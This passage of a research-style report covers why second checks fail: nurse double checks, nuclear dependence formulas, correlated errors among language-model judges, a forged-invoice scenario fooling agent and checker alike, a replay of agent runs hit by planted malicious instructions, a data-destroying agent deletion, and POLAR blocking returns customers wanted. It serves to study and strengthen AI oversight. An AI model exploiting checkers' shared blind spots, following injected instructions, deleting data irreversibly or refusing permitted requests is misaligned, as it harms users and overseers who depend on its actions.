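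Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward. The checks added about five minutes per set of drugs, with a confidence interval of about two to almost eight minutes.

### Telling the checker what to look for

The instructions a checker gets can matter more than whether there is a second checker. In a 2010 Canadian simulation by White and colleagues, ten chemotherapy nurses acted as second checkers. Each used the unit's old checklist to check seven infusion pumps that another nurse had programmed, and a new checklist to check seven more. The old checklist had a general instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's armband. The new one made this a separate item and told the nurse to check the name and record number.

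Nurses caught 3 of 20 errors in which the drug was for another patient (15%) with the old list, and 16 of 20 (80%) with the new one. Published accounts differ on the totals for all errors combined, but they agree on this result.

The new checklist also had a step for nurses to stop and consider whether the order made sense given everything they knew, but nurses caught none of the study's 30 errors of clinical judgment with either list. To find those errors, nurses had to know what treatment the patient should be getting, whereas they could find the others by comparing two pieces of information in front of them.

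The researchers had also reordered the items so that nurses would copy down the pump's settings before the prescription could influence what they saw, but the nurses did not catch more programming errors. The researchers suspected that a nurse who had just written down a wrong setting might expect the same number on the prescription and see it there. With only ten nurses, the study is too small to give precise rates, but the increase from 15% to 80% is too large to dismiss as chance.

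### How often nurses do the checks

In the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses did between 52% and 97% of required double checks. But such figures often count signatures, which don't prove that the second nurse checked anything. People also use "double check" for several procedures (Pfeiffer, 2020). One nurse may check the drug twice, two nurses may check one after the other, or one may read the prescription aloud while the other looks at the label. A hospital could report full compliance with any of these.

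Many nurses don't think a double check has to be independent. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, while three quarters preferred to do the check together. Even when people do a double check, they may skip most of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation about giving opioids safely, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. The most common item was the dose, which 48% checked.

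*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks and what might help. Nurses were less likely to do a check when they were interrupted or overworked, when no colleague was free, or when the medication room was crowded, so checks are most likely to be skipped when the ward is busiest. Some nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary, which can be sensible if they judge the risk correctly.

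Four of the 14 studies tried to improve adherence, using reminders, training with feedback, and audits based on barcode records. All reported some success, but Zhao and colleagues considered the evaluations limited and inconsistent. Better adherence would not necessarily reduce errors. The nurses in Sydney carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, with no measurable effect on errors.

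### The cost in time and money

In the Sydney study, a double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 107 hours per 1,000 checks. Across a 340-bed hospital, that came to 133 hours a day, costing around A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook's more recent estimate for one children's hospital is about 300 hours a day and $4.5 million a year. Her figure of $5 million a day for all of Australia is only a rough guide, because it would take around 400 hospitals with the same costs to reach that total.

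The Sydney figures leave out the time it takes to find a second nurse. In the US intensive care unit, this took 7.5 minutes on average and up to 32 minutes. The first nurse was locked out of other tasks on her computer until a second nurse signed off. Patients may also wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics, and the second nurse has to leave her own work.

Whether double checks are worth the time depends on how common and how harmful errors are. Suppose 1 set of drugs in 20 contains an error, and nurses perform as they did in the 2026 trial. Over 1,000 sets, double checks would take about 83 more hours than single checks and catch about six more errors, which is about 14 hours for each additional error caught. If only 1 set in 1,000 contains an error, each additional catch would take more than 700 hours. A hospital might accept that to catch an error likely to kill someone, but probably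 not to catch a harmless one.

British researchers are now testing whether hospitals can safely do fewer double checks. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in six clinical services across three National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals in England. In the pilot, a single check will become the default, and electronic records will no longer require a second signature. New and temporary nurses can use a "supported" single check, in which they check the drug themselves but briefly ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation. This resembles the voluntary checks that did better in Sydney. The pilot excludes cancer wards, which have their own checking procedures.

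If it goes well, the researchers plan a larger trial in which wards switch at different times, so that those still waiting can serve as a comparison. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025), from the same research program, expect some staff to be anxious about giving up double checks. They mention newly qualified nurses, nurses trained abroad and nurses from ethnic minorities, who face more disciplinary action after incidents. A second signature may protect these nurses from blame, whether or not it makes patients safer.

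### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared and what they counted:

| Study | Comparison | Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian wards for elderly patients, 1992 | Two nurses or one | Errors per 1,000 doses | 2.12 or 2.98 |
| Douglass and colleagues, simulation | Double or single check | Wrong vial caught | 100% or 54% |
| Sydney wards, required checks | Mostly primed checks, or incomplete and missing ones | Observed errors per 100 doses | 72 or 71 |
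| US intensive care unit | Required double check or single check | Reported errors | No significant difference |
| Simulation trial, 2026 | Independent double check or single check | Planted errors caught | 77.7% or 66.3% |

The two simulations in the table favor double checks, but the two recent studies of hospital practice found no benefit. The most likely reason is that nurses in the 2026 trial checked independently, because the researchers told them to, while nurses in Sydney almost never did. A double check can catch errors that one nurse misses, but a policy requiring it mostly produces a weaker kind of check.

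Double checks also catch some types of error better than others. A second nurse is good at noticing a wrong vial but much worse at noticing a wrong dose, and in the chemotherapy study the second nurse never noticed that the treatment itself was wrong. If a study combines these errors into one detection rate, that rate depends on how many of each type the study includes. Barcode scanners also catch many of the errors that are easiest for a second nurse to see, so double checks may add less in a modern hospital than they did in 1992.

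A second opinion can work in a busy hospital, though. Emergency patients usually have only one doctor, who often has to decide quickly with incomplete information, according to ACEP Now's *cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events*. In a randomized trial in emergency departments, pairs of doctors systematically cross-checked each other's patients. This significantly reduced adverse events, mainly by reducing near misses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*. The doctors were reviewing decisions about patients, which may be harder to do without paying attention than comparing a label with a prescription for the twentieth time in a shift.

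The evidence for independent checks is still mostly indirect. None of the trials compared them with checks in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect, so nobody has measured how many more errors independent checks catch.

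## What makes a second check independent

A second check can be independent in three ways. The checker can be a different person or program from the one that did the work. The checker can reach an answer without knowing the first party's answer, which is what ISMP means by an independent double check. Or the two parties' errors can be statistically unrelated, so that a mistake the first party misses is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Only statistical independence justifies multiplying the two miss rates, and a check can have the first two properties without it.

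Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* reports that a pharmacy technician at a Nashville hospital filled syringes with potassium phosphate and labeled them as mepivacaine, a local anesthetic. Four patients received the wrong drug. If the hospital had asked two nurses in separate rooms to identify the drug in a syringe, each would have read the label and written down "mepivacaine". The second nurse would have missed the error every time the first did, even though they were different people and neither knew the other's answer.

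### The arithmetic of two misses

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of errors. The share that both miss is *m* × *c*, where *c* is the conditional miss rate, the chance that the second checker misses an error that the first has missed.

If the checkers are statistically independent, *c* equals *m* and a fraction *m*² of the errors gets past both. Two such checkers who each miss 1 error in 20 would together miss 1 in 400. If the second checker always misses what the first one missed, *c* is 1 and the second check catches no additional errors.

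In the nurse trial of March 2026, nurses who checked alone missed 33.7% of the planted errors. If two nurses with that miss rate made their mistakes independently, both would miss 11.4% of the errors (0.337 × 0.337). The pairs in the trial missed 22.3%, almost twice as many. This implies that a second nurse missed about 66% of the errors the first had missed (22.3 / 33.7) and caught only about one in three, compared with the two in three caught by a nurse checking alone.

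This figure is a rough calculation from the study's two detection rates and does not appear in the study itself. Chance variation alone could put the true value anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The calculation also assumes that the first nurse in a pair missed as many errors as a nurse working alone.

That assumption matters because the calculation can't separate shared blind spots from reduced effort. If each nurse in a pair caught 53% of errors instead of 66%, both would miss about 22% (47% × 47%) even without shared blind spots, so reduced effort could explain the whole gap. Westbrook's estimate of the decline is smaller, at 10%. That would leave each nurse catching about 60%, and both would miss 16% if their misses were unrelated. Shared blind spots could account for the remaining 6 percentage points. But the trial measured the decline only in the first nurse, and the second may have relaxed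 more.

Two nurses with different training and habits can still share blind spots, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 60 of 100 errors are easy to see and 40 are hard, and each nurse misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 34 in all. Even if the nurses never influence each other, both will miss about 20 of the same errors, compared with the 12 expected from squaring the 34% miss rate. The overlap is larger because 28 of the first nurse's 34 misses are hard errors, so the errors left for the second nurse to catch are much harder on average than the original 100.

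The same effect can make a checker perform better in testing than in use. A checker that catches 90% of planted errors may catch a much smaller share of the errors a capable agent makes, because the agent has already avoided most of the easy ones.

Not every simulation shows this pattern. In the one at a UK children's hospital, pairs of nurses missed 12% of the problems, close to the 13% expected from the miss rate of nurses working alone if the two checks were independent. The samples were small, so the data fit a wide range of conditional miss rates, but the result is a reason not to assume that 66% holds everywhere.

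### How nuclear engineers handle dependence

If one nuclear plant operator checks another and both have the same error rate, the simplest estimate of the chance that both err is that rate squared. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, called the conditions under which this would be correct "most unusual". They also thought it unlikely that a checker would miss everything the first operator missed, so they defined three levels of dependence between these two extremes.

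Their handbook came out in final form in 1983, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five formulas are all versions of one:

*c* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*

Here *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The table applies the formulas to the nurses' miss rate and to a much better pair of checkers who each miss 1%.

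| Dependence | *d* | Conditional miss rate | Both miss, if *m* is 33.7% | Both miss, if *m* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *m* | 11.4% | 0.01% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*m*)/20 | 12.5% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*m*)/7 | 14.5% | 0.15% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *m*)/2 | 22.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 33.7% | 1% |

Under high dependence, the nurses' conditional miss rate would be (1 + 0.337)/2, or 67%, almost exactly the 66% the trial implies. The match is probably a coincidence, because Swain and Guttmann chose the values of *d* largely by judgment and hoped others would test them. Yang and Park write that the values never had a documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

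Yang and Park tried to estimate *d* from the mistakes of students running a simulated reactor. They got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Six of the eight estimates depend on a single student who got both actions wrong, so they are very uncertain. The estimates also describe one person doing two tasks, which may differ from one person checking another.

The last column of the table doesn't depend on the exact values. Two independent checkers who each miss 1% of errors would together let through 1 in 10,000, while two highly dependent ones would let through 1 in 200. Dependence therefore matters more as checkers get better, and a tiny risk estimate calculated by multiplying two low miss rates relies almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

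Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to choose a higher level of dependence when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. Two nurses on the same ward and shift, checking the same syringe together, meet nearly all of these conditions. If in doubt, an analyst should choose the higher level.

A tax return illustrates several levels of dependence. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice in a row, in the same order, will probably repeat any mistake, so Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence. Adding from the bottom instead of the top reduces the dependence to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 in either direction. Waiting a day makes the second addition practically independent, but a person who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misunderstand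 it again.

### Slips and misleading labels

ISMP distinguishes errors with internal causes from errors with external ones. An internal cause is a random lapse in one person's thinking, such as a slip in calculating a dose. A second person who does the calculation separately will rarely make the same slip, so the two answers will differ and somebody will investigate. An external cause is something in the surroundings, such as a misleading label, a confusing package or an unclear order, and it can mislead the second person in the same way as the first.

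A second person helps catch slips only if she repeats the work, rather than looking at the first person's answer and finding it plausible. Pairs of nurses in the sepsis simulation may have missed most of the wrong doses because the second nurse didn't repeat the work.

An external cause can also turn one mistake into several. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If he sets up the equipment wrongly, he will miscalibrate all three unless he notices the problem. They put the chance of a wrong setup at 1 in 100, and assumed that nine times out of ten he would become suspicious when the second instrument also needed adjusting. The chance of three wrong instruments is then 1 in 1,000. Treating the three as separate 1-in-100 errors would have given 1 in a million.

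A check can also fail because it examines the wrong thing. Lean Blog retells an anonymous nurse's unverified story from an online forum. The nurse had to inject the diuretic Lasix into a patient's vein and two units of insulin under the skin. A colleague checked the patient, the order, the blood sugar, the dose and the label on the insulin vial, and all were correct. But the nurse had drawn each drug into the syringe meant for the other and injected a whole vial of insulin into the vein, though the patient recovered.

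The conditional miss rate for that error was 100%, however careful the colleague was, because the policy did not require her to check what was in the syringes. An AI checker has the same weakness if it reads only the agent's description of its next action, not the tool call itself.

### Priming, deference and trust

Even when an error starts with one person, that person can pass it on to the checker. ISMP's example is a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects to see 5 units. If the syringe holds 50, she has to notice that it contradicts what she was just told. If the nurse had instead asked her to read how much the syringe contained, she would have had no number to confirm. Priming the checker with an answer makes her more likely to repeat the first person's mistake, which raises the conditional miss rate.

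Withholding the answer removes that influence, but others remain. ISMP lists deference to authority, where a checker has doubts but doesn't feel able to question a senior colleague, or lets the colleague talk her out of them. It also lists excessive trust. A checker who has never known a colleague to make a mistake may look at the first item, find it correct and skip the rest. Such trust is often reasonable, but if the colleague makes one error in 1,000 doses, a checker who assumes she is always right will miss it.

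Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) explains that the two people should compare answers only after both have finished. A junior nurse who has already written down "50 units" can still give in to a senior one, but there is a written record of the disagreement.

Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021) argue in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* that double-checking borrows from the engineering of purely technical systems, where a backup part does its job no matter what the main part is doing. People don't work that way because they are prone to social loafing, putting in less effort when others share the task. This is a good argument against assuming that a second nurse is as independent as a backup part. But it may overestimate how independent machines are, because they can fail together without any lapse of effort.

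### Programs written separately

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on each answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption behind this in an experiment published in 1986. Working separately, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile defense system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million test inputs.

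The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, while others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same inputs.

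Nobody had primed anyone, and the programs couldn't slack off or defer to each other, so the likely causes are the shared specification, the students' similar training and the difficulty of the problem.

The result refuted statistical independence, but a second program could still be useful. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random also failed about 2% of the time. Even the handbook's low level of dependence would have predicted a higher rate. The 2% rate is far above the 0.07% that independence predicts, but the second program would still usually have been right, so the degree of dependence matters more than whether there is any.

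### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A developer who wants a second check on an agent can easily use a model from another company and hide the agent's answer from it. The two models' errors may still be related, so the developer would need to measure whether they are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Such matches are dangerous for a checker that solves a problem itself and compares results, because the comparison shows no disagreement. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

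Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. After allowing for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

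Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are usually right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated how far two models' agreement exceeded chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

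similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

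They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Such a checker would be too lenient toward an agent that resembles it.

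If two models are too alike, adding more may not solve the problem, because they can all be wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models were wrong 28% to 36% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

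Kohli converts this overlap into a number of "effective" votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*). The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

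These results can be compared with the nurse trial because, for two checkers with equal miss rates, the correlation between their errors equals *d* in the nuclear formula. With an average error rate of 32% and a correlation of 0.39, the conditional miss rate is about 59%, a little lower than the nurses' 66%. The correlation ranged from 0.16 for the least correlated pair of models to 0.60 for the most correlated, which correspond to conditional miss rates of roughly 43% and 73%. Measuring which models make different mistakes is therefore worthwhile, and choosing models from different brands is a poor substitute.

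Some of Kohli's "errors" are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer division of the items. More importantly, none of these studies tested agents' tool calls. The models are also older than the best current ones. If errors keep becoming more similar as models improve, newer models will make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

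Two papers from August 2026 look for ways to catch mistakes that models share. *JuryProbe* studies panels of models that approve the same false factual claims when they have no outside source to consult, and it checks the riskiest approvals against evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* replaces one of seven models' votes with the result of a different verification procedure. This raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the models had split 4–3, but changed nothing when at least five of the seven agreed, because one vote cannot overturn a majority of five. A check based on different evidence is therefore most valuable if it can stop an action by itself, since models that all share a mistake can outvote a check that is only one vote among many.

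### Two models read a forged invoice

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a criminal sends it an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier but gives the criminal's bank account. The agent proposes a payment of $18,000. Without seeing that proposal, a checker model from another company reads the same invoice to determine how much the company owes and which account should receive it. It gives the same amount and account, and the payment goes through.

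The agent and the checker both read the document correctly. The error comes from outside them, and the checker is no better protected from it than the agent. Swain and Guttmann's tax example includes almost the same case. If a customer gives a tax firm false but believable records of his expenses, the firm won't catch the error because its calculations depend completely on those records, though it could easily catch a slip in his arithmetic.

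Suppose that out of 100 wrong payments, the agent misread a digit in 50 and accepted a forged invoice in the other 50. A second language model checks the payments and catches 49 of the misread digits but none of the forgeries. A third model reading the same invoices could catch at most one more error. Now suppose the company instead compares each account number with the one it already holds for the supplier. If this lookup catches all 50 misread digits and 45 of the forgeries, it catches 95 errors, almost twice as many as the second model.

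A real checker model might do better than this, since forgeries often contain clues such as a misspelled email address or an unusual request for urgency. But the agent also had the chance to notice those clues, and the research on correlated errors suggests that the checker would often judge them the same way.

The lookup is only as reliable as the source of the stored account number. If the criminal emailed "new bank details" a week earlier and someone updated the supplier's record from that email, the invoice and the record will match. A phone call to the supplier would expose the fraud, as long as the caller doesn't take the phone number from the invoice.

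## What makes an agent's action reversible

The forged invoice would do much less harm if the company could take its $18,000 back. Whether someone can undo an action depends on the circumstances as well as the action itself. After a delete request destroyed PocketOS's data, the company got it back only because Railway had backups at another site.

### Restoration, compensation and disclosure

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration, which means returning whatever an action changed to precisely its earlier state. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or a copy made before the action. Second, the agent's principal, the person or organization whose authority the agent uses, must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted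 on the change.

PocketOS met only the first condition. A full copy existed, but only Railway could restore it, and by the time it did, the deletion had disrupted the rental businesses. Similarly, an audit log may contain all the earlier values even if no one can use it to restore them.

When an action can't be reversed exactly, it may still be possible to compensate for it, which means making up for the action while some difference remains. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a store. The store can cancel the sale, but the sale may already have triggered an order to a supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Someone has to decide whether to cancel that order, keep the customer on the list, and offer a refund or store credit. These decisions depend on the store's policy,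 so even a perfect record of the store's earlier state wouldn't be enough to make them.

Some actions allow neither. If an agent emails a confidential customer list to a stranger, deleting the message doesn't undo what the stranger has learned. Disclosure is the clearest case of an irreversible action because no backup can reverse it.

### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into a scale from R0 to R4. The table's examples are tools they tested for Git, which programmers use to track versions of files, and SQLite, a small database.

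| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Committing (saving) a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
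| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes lined up for the next Git version | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery possible | Running a command that overwrites database rows | Never act alone |

Deleting a newly created table does not fully undo its creation if the table numbers its rows automatically, because SQLite also creates an internal table that stays behind. Overwriting rows is R4 because the tool makes each change permanent before it reports back, so a later "rollback" command cannot undo it. R3 also covers changes to access rights, login credentials, availability and physical objects.

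The class describes recovery, not severity, so an R2 action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. The policy stops an agent from taking an R4 action alone, but a person can authorize it.

A call's arguments can change its class. For example, a file-editing tool may have a harmless mode that previews a change without making it. The classifier therefore starts with the class that fits the tool's broadest effect, then checks the arguments against a list of rules in order. The first rule that matches sets the class. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the call keeps its starting class.

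A rule that lowers the class should match a specific harmless form of the call, because a call without alarming words can still be harmful. Database commands that begin with SELECT normally just read data, but they can call functions that change it. Options are also easy to overlook. An AI assistant that helped rate the tools suggested R0 for one that searches a web page, and missed its option to write the results to a file.

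Any call that the classifier doesn't recognize gets R4, because wrongly treating a deletion as R0 can destroy a company's data, which is much worse than asking someone to approve a harmless call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system with the opposite default. When an agent's task fails, the system looks for a way to compensate for each completed call, and if it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That would be dangerous as a rule for approvals, since actions that nobody knows how to undo would be treated as harmless.

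### How well do the labels hold up?

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0, 115 in R4, and only 88 in the three classes between. Of the tools that change anything, 57% are in R4. These figures count tools, not calls, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

Tools on Model Context Protocol servers can carry four labels, which the protocol calls hints. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. In March 2026 the protocol's maintainers explained that software should assume the worst about a tool without hints. But many servers omit them, and some software ignores the cautious defaults. A server's operator can also falsely label a tool that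 deletes files as read-only, so hints are useful only from a server the user trusts. The list of changes for the protocol's July 2026 revision doesn't include any changes to the hints.

None of the four hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action. To compare the hints with their own classes, Waghmare and Sufi assigned read-only tools to R0 and other tools that interact with the outside world to R4. They assigned the remaining tools to R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No tool is assigned to R2, because no hint indicates that compensation is possible.

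Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 (24.5%) had a different class under the hints than in the registry. The most important differences involve the 61 tools for which the two methods disagreed on whether to require approval. The hints would require approval for 41 tools that the registry would let through, and the registry would require it for 20 that the hints would let through. Ten of those 20 had a read-only hint but were R4 in the registry. Neither method is reliable enough to judge the other, so the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, but an operator should check those ten first.

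The registry did worse when Sufi reviewed it. He considered 150 tools and rated 148, and 75 of his ratings (51%) matched the registry's. Another 67 were higher than the registry's and 6 were lower. The test was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the tools, he approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

The 51% figure also overstates the disagreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and those were the hardest to agree on. Weighting each class by its real size would give a match rate of about 74%. But the disagreement is concentrated in R1, where it matters most because an agent may use R1 tools to change something without asking. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for only 1 of the 31 R1 tools. He rated the other 30 higher, so under his ratings they would all need approval.

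Much of the disagreement seems to come from how far the raters traced an action's consequences. Suppose an agent edits a shared document and the software automatically notifies everyone who follows it. The registry's convention is to rate the edit and ignore the incidental notification. A rater who counts the notification as disclosure will choose R4. Two companies could therefore use the same five classes and rate the same tool differently, unless they first agree on which effects count.

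### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than today's best. In 949 of the runs, testers had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those 949 runs, and in 29 of the 47, Waghmare and Sufi could trace the success to a particular action.

A simple rule of asking before every write would have held 18 of the 29 actions for approval, while Waghmare and Sufi's method would have held all 29. Their method adds a rule that once an agent has read any data, a call that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

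All 11 additional catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data in the address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, their method also caught only 18. With only 29 cases, even a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, assuming the cases were a fair sample of all attacks.

The method did not reduce approval requests. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule, or about 1.6 per run for each. Presumably few writes in these tests were exactly restorable, so there was little to exempt. A rule that required approval only for high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 requests, but it would have stopped only 9 of the 29 attack actions. The replay also can't show how many attacks a person would have refused, because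 nobody answered the requests.

### POLAR's search for an undo

A class doesn't tell anyone how to undo an action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system that looks for the steps. An expert first writes down which tools can reverse which others, and at what loss. Before each call that would change something, POLAR compares these entries with the current state of the database and tries to assemble a sequence of undo steps. It scores each step from 0 to 1:

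- If another tool exactly reverses the action, the step scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the entry.
- If the action is reversible only under some condition, the step scores *w* when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.
- If another tool compensates for the action, the step scores *w* × (1 − loss).
- If the action uses something up or reaches the outside world, the step scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

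Suppose an airline's agent is about to change the bags on a reservation and then the flight. Undoing the bag change scores 0.99. Rebooking the original flight means paying a fare difference, which counts as a loss of 0.10. With a confidence of 0.95, that step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The sequence gets the lower of the two scores, 0.855, and passes. If it also includes emailing the customer a travel certificate, that step scores 0, and the score for all three falls to 0.

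Scoring a sequence by its weakest step means that an irreversible step lowers the score no matter how many easy steps accompany it. But this method ignores losses that add up. A sequence of ten steps that each score 0.81 still scores 0.81, even if the customer pays a fee at every one. POLAR calculates a total loss only to choose among sequences that have already passed. It also never tests the undo steps, so a high score shows only that the expert's entries include a way to reverse the action, which may not work in practice.

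Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six mostly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task success improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the retailer, five of the six did worse, including one that fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

The retail losses probably occurred because POLAR often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers ask for. It blocked these actions because they affect the outside world, but an action can be hard to undo and still be exactly what the user wants.

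The airline gains may not come from the search for an undo either. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline's entries contain none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it improved task success by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. For a weak model that makes many bad bookings, refusing almost everything may help just as much as analyzing each action. The study also measured task success rather than harm prevented, so POLAR could have stopped some harmful errors that the results don't reflect.

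### Hard cases

Suppose an agent emails a client the wrong meeting time, then deletes the message after the client has read it. Waghmare and Sufi would rate sending the email R4. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scale but treats a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. That rating seems more sensible for a meeting time, but R4 is clearly right for a leaked customer list, where a correction would be useless. Since the same tool sends both messages, a useful rule would have to consider the message's content and recipient.

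It also matters whether anyone has read the message. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email system that an administrator could wind back to an earlier time, repair and run forward again. Readers would notice an inconsistency only if the repair changed a message they had already seen.

Restoring a file can cause a new loss. Suppose an agent damages one paragraph of a report, and a colleague then improves another. Putting back the saved copy repairs the damage and erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file:

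| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole saved copy | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge, using the saved copy for comparison | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's | Leaves the file alone |

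Merging did best, but when both edits affected the same line, someone still had to decide what to keep. Databases have the same problem. In another test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact earlier state but destroyed the new row. A test of an undo procedure should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives. Brown and Patterson's system addressed this by recording what users did and repeating those actions after the repair. Restoring a backup alone would have lost any mail that arrived after the backup was made.

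Waghmare and Sufi rate a Git commit R1 in their registry. The documented way to undo one, a "soft reset", worked in their ordinary tests but failed when the agent committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. The reset restored the files and the earlier version, but not the markers that recorded the unfinished merge. If a colleague had made a later commit, going back one step removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. The R1 label is right only if no merge was in progress when the agent committed and nobody has committed since.

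The class of a deletion depends almost entirely on what copies exist. If the user can restore the file from a version history, and nobody outside has relied on its absence, the deletion is R1. William Baude recovered his lecture notes this way, through Dropbox. If only the hosting company's staff can restore the file, as at PocketOS, the deletion is R3. If no copy exists, it is R4. A backup also has to be stored where the same action can't delete it. PocketOS had backups on the volume that was deleted.

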